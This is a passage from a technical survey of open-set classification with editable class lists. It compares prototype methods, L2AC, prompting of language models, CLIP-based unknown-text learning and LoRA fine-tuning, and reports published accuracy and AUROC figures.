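DNNC's developers also tuned its threshold using 100 novel requests, which a new system may not have. DNNC cannot replace L2AC's meta-classifier as it stands, because after training on inference data it is still fine-tuned on pairs from the known classes. For 150 intents with ten examples each, this means 13,500 pairs from the same class and 2,235,000 from different classes. The developers consider this step necessary because requests differ from the inference data, and because sharing an intent differs slightly from one sentence implying another. They report no scores without it. The fine-tuning takes only about 90 seconds for a set of 15 intents, but it has to be repeated when somebody adds a class.

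### Putting the examples in a prompt

Generative language models can classify from examples in their prompt, with no change to their weights. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026) uses a typical layout for images. The prompt contains each example image followed by its class name, then the new image and a numbered list of the classes. A program extracts the chosen number from the model's answer. To add a class, the developer adds a few lines to the prompt. This layout has no option for rejecting an input, so the developer has to add one, such as "none of these".

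A developer can also supply examples for that option. *SCOPE* (2026), a system that checks whether pilots have correctly repeated instructions from air traffic control, retrieves examples for every known class and for the unknown class. That may suit a narrow field where the unknown cases resemble one another. It suits a shop less well because unknown products vary widely, and examples of garden hoses and wedding invitations hardly help a model recognize an air fryer as unknown.

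In *Few-Shot Open-Set Classification via Reasoning-Aware Decomposition*, Singh and Yannakoudakis (2025) examined how much small models rely on the examples they are given. They gave four models of 2 to 13 billion parameters eight examples of each of four classes from MultiNERD, a collection of texts in which names of people, animals, places and so on are marked. The models then had to classify items from ten classes or answer "none of these". The classes had their ordinary names, such as "Person" and "Animal", in one condition and were called "A", "B" and so on in the other.

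All four models did well with the ordinary names and much worse with the letters, especially at rejecting novel items. With a name like "Animal", a model can use what it learned about animals in pretraining and largely ignore the examples. With "A", it has to infer the class from the examples, as L2AC always does. This matters for an editable list because many real classes have unhelpful names, such as a product code or "miscellaneous gifts".

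The scoring also inflated the models' results in the first condition. Singh and Yannakoudakis counted any answer outside the four known classes as a rejection, so a model got credit for labelling a city "Location" instead of answering "none of these". A program that reads the answers could apply the same rule in practice, but only when the model gives a name that isn't on the list.

Class names alone don't define the boundaries between classes either. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, gave 41 models of up to 9 billion parameters a list of intent names and no examples. Average accuracy was 81% on a test with seven intents and 47% on CLINC150, which has 150. On a third test, the most common mistake for 21 of the models was to label a request to play music as a question about music. An operator can define a boundary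 like that by storing a few examples on each side of it, provided the model uses them.

Singh and Yannakoudakis developed W-GFN to make small models use the examples. A language model with 3 billion parameters writes short descriptions of the examples and of the input. A trained copy of the model learns which descriptions lead to which label. For each class, the system models how the scores of the original and the trained copy differ when the label is wrong. It accepts a class if the input's scores depart strongly from that pattern, and rejects the input if it accepts no class. The system then takes a vote across several descriptions of the same input.

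The table compares it with ordinary prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. All classes have anonymous labels and eight examples each. Each result lists the F1 score for known classes first, then the F1 score for novel ones.

| Known classes | Prompting, 3 billion parameters | W-GFN, 3 billion | Prompting, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 emotions (fear, love, gratitude) | 0.31 / 0.40 | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.76 |
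| 4 emotions (admiration, gratitude, anger, fear) | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.56 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.51 |
| 4 kinds of name (disease, food, cosmos, location) | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.72 / 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.93 |
| 10 domains of CLINC150 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.45 |

W-GFN clearly helps the small model, but the large model does much better on the names and the CLINC150 domains without any training. W-GFN also trains on the known classes, so it loses the main advantage of prompting. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples was not a workable alternative, since on CLINC150 it scored 0.63 for known classes and 0.00 for novel ones.

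The results of prompting a small model can depend on the prompt's wording and the number of examples. When the prompt didn't mention that some inputs might belong to none of the classes, the 3-billion-parameter model's score for novel inputs fell from 0.21 to 0.00 on CLINC150 and from 0.36 to 0.09 on the four kinds of name, while its scores for known classes hardly changed. Adding examples sometimes lowered its scores too. With fear, love and gratitude as the known classes, its score for novel inputs was 0.59 with four examples per class, 0.40 with eight and 0.10 with sixteen, and its score for known classes also fell a little.

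### Larger and newer models

These findings are about small models, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the table already behaves differently. No published test appears to give a 2026 frontier model a changing list of classes, each defined by examples, and measure how often it accepts novel inputs as known, so the nearest evidence comes from other tasks.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025, on 300 answerable and 253 unanswerable questions about images. With a standard instruction, Claude abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-5 on 4.9%. A much stronger instruction to abstain raised these rates to 41.7% and 37.2%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 59.7% for Claude and from 68.3% to 61.8% for GPT-5. The wording of the prompt therefore acted as a crude rejection threshold. However, the test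 used unanswerable questions, which differ from novel classes, and whether current models behave the same way is an open question.

A developer with access to a model's internal scores can set the threshold more precisely. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, trained a simple detector on the scores that a 3-billion-parameter model assigns to the first word of its answer. When the detector flags an answer, the system replaces it with "none of the above". At the detector's default threshold, the system replaced 298 correct answers. At a threshold chosen to keep every correct answer in the calibration data, it also kept every correct answer in the test, but it raised correct abstentions by only 7.3 percentage points.

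Tests of large models as image classifiers often don't measure whether the model can reject an image that belongs to none of the known classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a multiple-choice task with four options, one of which is always right, and a task in which the model picks from all 1,000 class names in the dataset. A model could score well on such tasks and still assign images of new classes to known ones, such as labeling every air fryer a toaster.

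### Teaching a model to answer "unknown"

*Beyond the Known* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnLLM, which trains a language model to reject novel texts without showing it any. Each training prompt lists only some of the known classes, and the list changes between prompts. The right answer is the text's class if that class is listed, and "unknown" otherwise. A kettle review, for example, might appear once with the options kettles and blenders, where the answer is "kettles", and once with toasters and blenders, where the answer is "unknown". UnLLM therefore needs no artificial texts to serve as unknowns. In earlier work, *Open Set Relation Extraction via Unknown-Aware Training* (2023) created such texts by making small but critical changes to known examples until the model mistook them for a known class. UnLLM outperformed earlier methods on six benchmarks.

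L2AC and PEELER also change a class's role from one practice task to the next, but UnLLM does this with the same classes it must later recognize.

*Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk this brings. The model can get every training prompt right by a shortcut. It picks the best-fitting of all its training classes, then answers "unknown" if that class isn't on the prompt's list. In use, the prompt lists all the known classes, so the best-fitting one is always there, and a model that had learned only the shortcut would never reject anything. For example, an air fryer fits toasters best, and toasters are on the list, so the model would accept it.

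Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens with radio signals, where the task is to recognize how a signal encodes information. Their system, OSCAL, feeds the waveform into a small pretrained language model, which they adapt by training 1.7% of the parameters. Every training signal appears with two lists, each containing half of the known classes, so the right answer is a class for one list and "unknown" for the other. Their experiments indicate that language pretraining is what allows the model to go from answering "unknown" for classes missing from a list to doing so for classes absent from training.

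OSCAL checks the model's answer by measuring the margin by which the best class beats "unknown" and comparing it with the usual margin for signals assigned to that class. It sets the threshold so that about 5% of known signals in a calibration set fall below it. A class added after training would therefore need its own calibration signals, and even then it would be new to the model. Zhang and colleagues didn't test adding one.

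### Adding an image class by its name

For images, the most widely used pretrained model in this research is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and another for text, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. *SPOT* (Zheng, 2026) describes the procedure: a user writes a short description of each class, and CLIP assigns an image to the description with the most similar embedding. The text embedding acts as a prototype. To add air fryers, the shop encodes "a photo of an air fryer" and needs no pictures. If it has some, it can use the mean of their embeddings instead, or adjust the text to fit them.

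CLIP normally multiplies the similarities by about 100 and then applies softmax to turn them into probabilities. Suppose a picture of an air fryer has a cosine of 0.26 with "toaster", 0.22 with "kettle" and 0.21 with "blender" (the numbers are invented). "Toaster" then gets a probability of 0.98. CLIP has very likely seen air fryers in pretraining, but that doesn't help while "air fryer" is missing from the list of names. If the shop adds "air fryer" and its cosine with the picture is 0.30, it gets 0.98 instead.

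A text for "none of these" would solve the problem, but nobody can describe everything that isn't a kettle, toaster or blender. *Unknown Text Learning for CLIP-Based Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the system learn such texts. The method finds the 100 main directions in which the embeddings of about 1,000 class names vary, then mixes those directions to build artificial "unknown" words. Training uses only images of known classes and adjusts the mixture so that each image gets a high probability for the right class and a small fixed probability, rather than zero, for the unknown text. The unknown text therefore stays close to the known classes without matching any of them. If its cosine similarity with the air fryer image in the example is 0.28, the toaster's probability drops from 0.98 to 0.12, and a threshold can reject the image.

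The method, UTL, rejects novel images much better than CLIP alone. Ma and colleagues tested it with the 1,000 ImageNet categories as the known set and another 1,000 categories as novel, either quite different from the known ones ("easy") or similar to them ("hard"). The results are AUROCs in per cent, using the smaller of the study's two image encoders. CoOp is an earlier method that learns the wording around the class names but has no unknown text.

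| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, names only | 70.1 | 58.2 |
| CoOp, 16 images per class | 69.5 | 58.4 |
| UTL, 16 images per class | 78.6 | 69.7 |

Training on sixteen images per class did not improve rejection when it used only the known classes, but improved it by 8 to 12 points with the unknown text. Even so, 69.7% is closer to chance than to perfect separation.

On the five-class miniImageNet test, UTL had an AUROC of 87.05% with one example per class and 89.59% with five. HDFA, the best of the methods trained on miniImageNet itself, had 76.53% and 84.59%. UTL's accuracy was also higher, by 19 points with one example and 11 with five. Most of that lead probably comes from CLIP, which was pretrained on far more data.

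UTL fits its texts to images of the current known classes, so the texts presumably have to be fitted again whenever the list of classes changes. Simpler designs avoid this refitting. *Catching the Unknown with Limited Data* (Abdar, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) also trains prompts for CLIP, but rejects an image if its similarity to the prompts is below a threshold. *RSAJEV* (2026), a system for satellite and aerial images, trains nothing and is the same as the prototype baseline, with a large pretrained model as the encoder.

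### Classes that are rare in pretraining

A name is useful only if CLIP has learned what it refers to. *LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) gives the example of anarsa, a traditional Indian sweet. CLIP labelled none of the anarsa pictures correctly, because its embedding of the word had little in common with its embeddings of the pictures.

One remedy is to leave CLIP unchanged and adjust only the vector for the new word until it matches a few pictures. This raised accuracy on anarsa from 0% to 100%. But when Agarwal and colleagues then used the same method to add malapua, a similar-looking sweet, accuracy on anarsa dropped to 30%. Both words now meant something like "round, golden-brown food". The embedding of anarsa had also moved away from other sweets and towards savoury snacks.

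LiteEmbed adds two constraints. A language model proposes broader categories for the new class, such as "dessert", and classes that look similar to it. LiteEmbed then finds the directions in which the embeddings of all these names vary. In CLIP, the directions of greatest variation mostly separate broad categories such as cats and cars, while those of less variation separate breeds of cat. The first constraint keeps the new word close to its broader categories along the directions of greatest variation, and the second pushes it away from the similar-looking classes along the other directions. On 80 Indian dishes with four pictures each, accuracy was 39.1% for plain CLIP, 45.3% after matching the pictures alone, 52.6% with the first constraint added and 69.1% with both.

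Across eight collections, five of them built from classes that emerged after 2023, LiteEmbed averaged 58.7%, compared with 23.2% for plain CLIP and 44.0% for CoOp. Each addition takes 5,000 optimization steps, which is more work than storing four embeddings, but it leaves both encoders and all other words unchanged.

Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether their method can reject unknown inputs, and their figures suggest that setting a rejection threshold would need care. In plain CLIP, the average cosine similarity between an Indian dish's pictures and its name was 0.28, and individual dishes ranged from 0.18 to 0.35. After LiteEmbed adjusted the names, the range was 0.33 to 0.42. If a list mixed adjusted and unadjusted names, a single threshold of 0.33 would suit the adjusted names but reject most pictures of the dishes with unadjusted names. The operator would probably have to set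 a threshold for each class or adjust every name.

### Is a good encoder enough?

If a pretrained encoder places every class in its own region, a distance threshold might replace a trained meta-classifier. Vaze and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2022, claiming that open-set recognition needs only a good ordinary classifier. They found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tended to be better at rejecting novel ones. They also found that a simple rule, which rejects an input if its highest class score before softmax is low, could compete with specialized methods.

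Some newer results support the simple approach. When Ma and colleagues replaced the softmax probability in UTL with the highest raw score, AUROC on the "hard" ImageNet test rose from 61.9% to 76.5%, using a larger encoder than in the table above. The change adds no computation, and the 14.6-point gain is larger than the gain from the unknown text in that table. On small tests, with four to twenty known classes, the softmax probability was slightly better. A training-free method called LMC also slightly outperformed UTL on three small benchmarks built from CIFAR images, on a measure that combines accuracy with rejection, even though UTL used 16 images per class. On the harder TinyImageNet, LMC was 4.6 points behind UTL.

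The link between accuracy and rejection is less dependable. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of methods on TinyImageNet, an older method, CPN, is more accurate than Vaze and colleagues' classifier (81.4% against 71.2%) but has a lower AUROC (63.9% against 83.0%). This is only a weak counterexample, because the two may have used different networks and training. A better one comes from two CLIP-based methods tested on a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes. M-Tuning is more accurate than UTL (81.7% against 68.1%) but has a lower AUROC (78.9% against 87.6%).

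The radio experiment is the most direct test because Zhang and colleagues applied the highest-score rule to the same pretrained model that OSCAL uses, after standard fine-tuning on the known classes. They held out two to five of the 11 signal types as novel. The last column shows the share of novel signals accepted as known at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. All figures are percentages.

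| Novel types | Accuracy on known types, highest-score rule | AUROC, highest score / OSCAL | Novel signals accepted, highest score / OSCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.0 | 90.6 / 90.5 | 48 / 56 |
| 3 | 98.0 | 80.4 / 74.3 | 91 / 71 |
| 4 | 97.9 | 59.6 / 91.6 | 74 / 42 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 74.3 / 82.0 | 68 / 90 |

Accuracy stayed between 97% and 99% while the AUROC of the simple rule ranged from 60% to 91%, so an accurate classifier was not enough here to detect novel signals reliably. OSCAL's AUROC varied less, but it was slightly lower than the simple rule's in the first row and clearly lower in the second, and OSCAL accepted 90% of the novel signals in the last row. Zhang and colleagues also compared OSCAL with 17 other methods. For nine of them, AUROC varied by 20 points or more depending on which types were novel. The other eight, which turn the signal into text for a language model, did badly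 every time. A developer who tests a method on one choice of novel classes therefore learns little about how it will perform on another.

This result doesn't settle the dispute. The radio encoder had trained only on the known types, while the defenders of simple rules have in mind an encoder trained on much broader data. On CLINC150, the nearest-example rule was only about 50% accurate with an encoder that hadn't trained on the intents, but that encoder dates from 2019. Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle the question for L2AC. It would run L2AC's meta-classifier and a plain distance threshold on the same modern encoder, and test both on classes that weren't used to train or tune any part of either system.

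### Were the novel classes already familiar?

It is hard to find classes that are new to a model trained on much of the internet. In the miniImageNet experiments of the previous section, researchers kept the 20 test classes out of the training data, but CLIP's training had no such restriction. Given only the names of 64 miniImageNet classes, CLIP labels 91.6% of the pictures correctly. Agarwal and colleagues also test it on 60 television series from a collection made to contain what CLIP hasn't seen, and it labels only 2.6% correctly, barely above chance. The gap is too large to ignore, although television series may be harder to tell apart in themselves.

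Ma and colleagues removed the names of the novel classes from the words they used to build the unknown text. This kept the names out of UTL's own training, but CLIP, which UTL uses, had probably already been trained on pictures and captions of those classes. HDFA, which UTL outperformed, had not been trained on them, so the two were probably not compared on equal terms.

The strongest evidence that exposure matters comes from the newest models. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frontier models could name a text's author without a list of candidates, samples of anyone's writing or access to the web, so every author was in effect a class with no stored examples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. It also named a co-author of 46% of scientific papers published after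 its training ended. The authors themselves were not new, however, and a test that only checks whether its inputs are recent can miss this, because a model may know a class well from older examples.

Claude Opus 5.5 was much worse at naming writers it knew less well. It identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it had rated as well known to it, 20% of those by authors it had rated as moderately familiar, and none of 91 stories by unknown authors. Desai and colleagues also asked which company's model had produced a text. Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight companies, accuracy was at most 35%, and the frontier models usually attributed texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that these companies may have trained their models on the outputs of the leading ones, which would make the styles truly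 similar. In an open-set system whose known classes were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, errors like these would be false acceptances.

Erlygin and Zaytsev list authorship among the natural uses of open-set text classification, since a system has to tell known writers from impostors. Desai and colleagues didn't test for impostors, and their prompt required a best answer even when the model was unsure. But the models' output also included a confidence level, and Fable 5.2's answers were right 87% of the time when that level was 25% or more. So a confidence threshold might work as a rejection rule for a frontier model, at least for classes as familiar as these authors.

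For an operator, a pretrained model's familiarity with a new class is a legitimate advantage. A shop that has never sold air fryers benefits from an encoder trained on thousands of examples of them. But the same scores aren't a reliable guide to performance on a disease first described last month or a product that doesn't exist yet. Desai and colleagues found that a model's own rating of its familiarity with an author predicts whether it can recognize that author's work. A tester could ask the model to rate its familiarity with each novel class, then report results for familiar and unfamiliar classes separately.

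## What is gained and lost by leaving the model's weights unchanged?

A shop that wants its classifier to recognize air fryers can retrain the whole network, train a small add-on, store a prototype, or store examples for a meta-classifier such as L2AC's. Only the last two leave the weights unchanged. With these two, adding a class takes little computation and the network keeps what it has learned about old classes, but the system can recognize a new class only by features its encoder already extracts.

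The usual add-on is an adapter made by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. At rank 8, B and A together contain 12,288, and training adjusts only those. But the sum W applies to every input, so an adapter trained on air fryers can also change how the network processes toasters.

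### What each method costs

The table assumes 75 known classes with 100 examples each, as in the largest Amazon test.

| Method | Work to add a class | Work per input | Storage | Effect on old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Train on the examples of all classes | One pass through the network | All training examples, for the next retraining | The network learns them again each time |
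| LoRA fine-tuning | Train on the new examples | One pass through the network | The adapter and one row of output weights per class | Accuracy can fall sharply |
| Prototype | Embed the new examples and average them | One encoder pass, 75 distances | One vector per class | Their prototypes stay the same, but the new class can take some of their inputs |
| L2AC | Embed the new examples | One encoder pass, 7,500 cosines, 375 matching-network evaluations, 75 votes | 100 vectors per class | Their probabilities stay the same, but the new class can take some of their inputs |

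The 375 matching-network evaluations account for nearly all of L2AC's extra work. For embeddings of d numbers, a cosine takes about d multiplications, while the first layer of the matching network takes 2d × 512, or 1,024d. The ranker therefore takes 7,500d multiplications and the matching network 384,000d, while the prototype method takes 75d. After the encoder has run, L2AC does about 5,200 times as much arithmetic as the prototype method. Storing 50 examples per class instead of 100 would hardly change this ratio. Using one neighbour instead of five would cut the work by almost four fifths, but it lowered L2AC's scores in the Amazon test.

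Whether L2AC's comparison time matters depends on how long the encoder takes. Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026), in *The Geometry Is the Memory*, timed a common image encoder on an ordinary processor at 28 milliseconds per image. A linear classifier for 100 classes, which does about the same arithmetic as comparing an embedding with 100 prototypes, added about 3 microseconds. Scaling that up gives very roughly 13 milliseconds for L2AC with 75 classes, or half an encoder pass. The work grows in proportion to the number of classes, so 750 classes would take about 130 milliseconds. An operator could limit this by running the meta-classifier only on the most similar classes, much as DNNC reads only 20 retrieved text pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest running the comparisons in parallel but leave that to future work.

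L2AC also requires training its encoder and meta-classifier once, on about half a million labelled products. A prototype system with a downloaded encoder needs no such training, so L2AC is worth training only if the operator adds many classes or the trained comparison is clearly more accurate.

*TAP* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent measurements of training time. Its method leaves CLIP's two encoders frozen, stores statistics about each class, and trains only a few numbers per class, which weight different wordings of the class name. Learning 200 classes in ten batches took 161 seconds, compared with 1,729 and 2,410 seconds for two methods that adapt the model. It was also faster per image, at 3.15 milliseconds compared with 5.92 and 39.37.

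Storage is rarely a problem on a server. With 768 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number, a prototype takes 3 kilobytes and L2AC's 100 examples take 307 kilobytes. An adapter in Heidari and colleagues' system takes 1.18 megabytes for five classes, or 236 kilobytes per class, so storing the examples takes only about 30% more space. The operator may also want to keep the original products or photographs, because switching to a new encoder would make all the stored embeddings useless.

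### What fine-tuning does to rejection

Some voice assistants can learn personal commands, such as a nickname for a household routine. In *Does Personalization Break Trust?*, Prajapati and Pushp (2026) measured how this affects an assistant's ability to reject requests that match none of its intents. They trained DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter language model, on a set of intents, then added new intents by LoRA fine-tuning on five examples of each new intent and none of the old ones. They kept the output weights for the old intents fixed.

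They repeated this five times on each of five public collections of requests. Only CLINC150 comes with novel requests, so on the other four they held out some intents to serve as novel. The table gives the average AUROC for rejection, first with the usual score (one minus the highest softmax probability) and then with a distance-based score explained below. The last two columns show the share of false acceptances that the model assigned to a new intent, and the share expected if it had spread them evenly over all intents.

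| Collection | Before, softmax | After, softmax | After, distance | False acceptances assigned to new intents | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.964 | 0.886 | 0.970 | 68% | 3% |
| Banking77 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.878 | 54% | 8% |
| HWU64 | 0.866 | 0.769 | 0.868 | 55% | 9% |
| SNIPS | 0.945 | 0.687 | 0.874 | 90% | 33% |
| MASSIVE | 0.842 | 0.787 | 0.847 | 32% | 10% |

Rejection with the softmax score got worse on all five collections. The new intents received between 2.7 and 20.4 times as many false acceptances as they would have if these were spread evenly across all intents. After a user teaches the assistant a command to lock the doors, it may therefore lock them in response to unrelated remarks.

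Accuracy on the old intents also fell, by 8 to 31 points depending on the collection. Prajapati and Pushp mention this loss only among the limitations. Their abstract reports that accuracy on known requests is preserved, but they measured this on the newly taught intents. The loss is consistent with catastrophic forgetting, since the training included no old examples. Mixing some in would probably reduce the loss, but they didn't test that.

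Much of the drop in AUROC came from the softmax score rather than from the embeddings. To separate the two, Prajapati and Pushp repeated the comparison with the Mahalanobis distance, which PEELER also uses in a simpler form. Here z is the input's embedding, μ_c is the mean of intent c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all intents, which describes how embeddings vary within an intent:

D(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

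When this score was used both before and after fine-tuning, AUROC fell by only 0.004 on CLINC150, 0.023 on HWU64, 0.027 on Banking77 and MASSIVE, and 0.091 on SNIPS. The softmax score therefore accounted for between half and 95% of the original drop, probably because fine-tuning only on new intents trains the network to give those intents high probabilities whatever the input.

Switching to the distance score after fine-tuning brought AUROC back to slightly above its original level on every collection except SNIPS. Prajapati and Pushp count a clear improvement over softmax on only three collections, because the confidence intervals overlap on Banking77 and HWU64. Part of the gain does not come from repairing the damage done by fine-tuning, because the distance score was already better beforehand. On CLINC150, for example, adding the drops back to the final scores gives 0.974 for distance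 and 0.964 for softmax. Switching scores did not recover the accuracy lost on old intents.

The distance score took 2.2 milliseconds per request on a single processor core, compared with 1.4 microseconds for softmax, and 2.67 mebibytes of memory. That is short enough for a conversation, and it could probably be much shorter. Multiplying out the formula gives

zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every intent, so the system needs to compute it only once per request. It can compute Σ⁻¹μ_c and the last term in advance. For 145 intents and 768 numbers per embedding, this reduces the number of multiplications from about 86 million to 0.7 million. Heidari and colleagues use the same rearrangement in their system.

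The 2.2 milliseconds don't include refitting the means and covariance, which have to match the current encoder. After each round of fine-tuning, Prajapati and Pushp refitted them on the training examples of both old and new intents. A device would have to keep those examples and embed all of them again. Stored thresholds also have to match the encoder. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data*, keep a centre and a radius for each class and reject an input that lies outside the radius of the nearest class. If later training moves the embeddings, an old radius no longer encloses the same inputs.

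Prajapati and Pushp also fine-tuned the whole network as a control, which harmed rejection less than LoRA did on all five collections (0.947 on CLINC150 and 0.861 on SNIPS, with the softmax score). This doesn't show that adapters are more harmful in general, because the learning rate for LoRA was 50 times higher.

The experiment did not include a system with frozen weights, so it doesn't measure how much rejection performance a prototype system or L2AC would have preserved. Freezing the weights would prevent any loss caused by moving embeddings. But the number of intents also grew between the two measurements, from four to six on SNIPS, which can make rejection harder even with frozen weights. This growth may explain some of the drop that remained with the distance score.

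### Forgetting without changing the weights

Frozen weights don't fully protect old classes either, as an experiment on malicious network traffic shows. In *Adapter-Based Few-Shot Continual Learning for Malicious Packet Recognition*, Stein, Francia and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to fill in missing bytes in network packets, then used LoRA to adapt it to three or four types of attack, with 500 examples of each. They then added more attack types in three rounds, with five examples of each. One version froze the encoder after the initial types and stored a prototype for each new type. The other kept updating the adapter, using the new examples and five stored examples of each earlier type. The table shows the percentage accuracy on all types known so far.

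| Dataset | Known types | Frozen encoder, prototypes | Continued LoRA updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 7 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 10 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 13 | 61.1 | 59.5 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 3 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 5 | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 7 | 64.7 | 53.7 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 9 | 58.6 | 50.0 |

Updating the weights worked slightly better than freezing them after the first round on CIC-IDS2017, but the differences on that dataset are all smaller than the variation between runs. On UNSW-NB15, freezing the weights was clearly better from the second round on.

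Stein and colleagues also measured forgetting, the average drop in each old type's accuracy from its best earlier level. On CIC-IDS2017, the final drop was 8.6 points with the frozen encoder and 20.0 with the updated one. On UNSW-NB15, it was 9.1 and 17.8. The frozen system lost accuracy on old types because it assigned some of their packets to new prototypes. On CIC-IDS2017, the updated system forgot more than twice as much but finished with nearly the same overall accuracy as the frozen one, so it was probably better at recognizing the new types.

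The updates also required stored packets, and storing one example per type instead of five reduced final accuracy to 53.2% and 40.7%. Stein and colleagues regard a store of live malicious code as a security risk, which is another reason to prefer prototypes. Their test contained no packets from unknown attack types, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier rejects them.

One paper on network attacks acknowledges that a frozen encoder may fail on attacks very different from its training data, but argues that the variety of the added attack types addresses this concern. This argument is weak for attacks on other kinds of network, because the initial and added types come from the same collection of traffic.

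### When the encoder lacks the right features

An experiment with a tiny infrared sensor is a clearer example of this limit. The sensor sees a person as a grid of 16 × 16 temperatures and has 16 kilobytes of memory for data. Motetti, Dugas du Villard and colleagues (2026), in *MAUPITI*, gave it a small encoder and a prototype for each pose, such as standing or raising the left arm. For each labelled example of a pose, the sensor moves the prototype m a little towards the example's embedding z, where N is the number of examples so far:

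m ← m + (z − m) / N

The update takes less than 0.12 milliseconds, and the sensor doesn't have to keep the example. Five prototypes of 64 numbers each take up 1.28 kilobytes, while four stored images of each pose would take up about 5 kilobytes.

When the encoder had trained on four of the five poses and the sensor learned the fifth from four examples, accuracy over all five was 88%. When the encoder had trained on only three poses and the sensor learned the other two, accuracy fell to 68%. Motetti and colleagues attribute the drop to fitting new poses into a space that training had arranged for others. Nearly doubling the encoder's size raised the 68% by only one point, so capacity was not the main constraint. In both cases, prototypes did at least about as well as fine-tuning without stored examples. But Motetti and colleagues consider prototypes competitive with fine-tuning on stored examples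 only in the case with one new pose.

Prototypes can perform poorly even when the encoder's features are good enough to tell the classes apart. Wang and colleagues tested several methods, all using the same version of CLIP, on 100 types of aircraft added in batches. Plain prototypes, which average the frozen features of each class, ended at 47.9% accuracy, while the best method that adapted the model reached 60.8%. TAP reached 64.6% with the same frozen encoder, so the features did contain the differences between the aircraft, but the averages failed to capture them.

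TAP also stores how the embeddings of each class vary around the mean. A covariance estimated from the images of one class is unreliable, so TAP mixes it with the shared one:

Σ = (1 − α) Σ_shared + α Σ_c + λI

The last term is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday objects, using each class's own covariance gave 71.2% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for plain prototypes. Mixing in the shared covariance with α = 0.1 raised accuracy to 81.3%, and adding CLIP's text embeddings raised it to 83.1%. TAP beat all the adapted methods in the study on nine datasets, each tested in two ways.

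A covariance matrix for embeddings of 512 numbers takes as much space as about 256 stored embeddings, so TAP needs more storage per class than L2AC does with 100 examples. The shared covariance changes with every added class, which can alter decisions about earlier classes. Wang and colleagues tested only inputs from known classes.

Updating the weights did work better on images that looked unlike anything in the encoder's training data. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (Nguyen-Lam, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system, which trains a small component on top of a frozen DINOv2 encoder, with published results for DUCA, which keeps retraining its network. The classes stayed the same while the style of the images changed from photographs to clip art, paintings, sketches and finally doodles drawn in 20 seconds. The system with the frozen encoder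 scored higher on five of the six styles and averaged 69.5% against DUCA's 49.3%, but on the doodles it scored 43.1% against DUCA's 60.6%.

Nguyen-Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because DUCA's network is smaller and starts from scratch. That makes its win on the doodles more striking, although training on them last may have helped. Adding a small adapter to the frozen system lowered its accuracy on the doodles by another 1.8 points. The adapter came after the encoder, so it could rearrange the features but not supply missing ones.

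Covariate shift of this kind can also begin after deployment, for instance if the shop's suppliers switch from photographs to line drawings. Storing some drawings of each class can fix this if the encoder extracts useful features from drawings. The sensor's running average adapts more slowly, because after 100 examples, each new one moves the prototype only 1% of the way toward itself.

Frozen features can also be a poor basis for rejecting novel inputs. Heidari and colleagues used an encoder pretrained on a large set of ordinary images and treated 80 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and 20 as novel. The Mahalanobis distance, which had worked well for Prajapati and Pushp, had an AUROC of only 0.722. On ImageNet-R, with 160 known and 40 novel classes, its AUROC was 0.596, and that of the distance to the nearest stored examples was 0.535, barely above chance. Subtracting the distance to a single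 distribution fitted to all the known data raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.887 on CIFAR-100 and 0.768 on ImageNet-R. But at a threshold that accepts 95% of the known ImageNet-R images, this version still accepted 80% of the novel ones as known.

### A separate adapter for each batch

Heidari and colleagues' main system, ContLoRA, is a compromise between updating weights and freezing them. It trains a new adapter for each batch of classes and then freezes it, so later training can't damage it. For each input, the original encoder first estimates which batches the input could belong to. The system then switches on the adapters for the three most likely batches at reduced strength and processes the input again. It builds its final classifier from stored averages and covariances, so it keeps no old images or embeddings.

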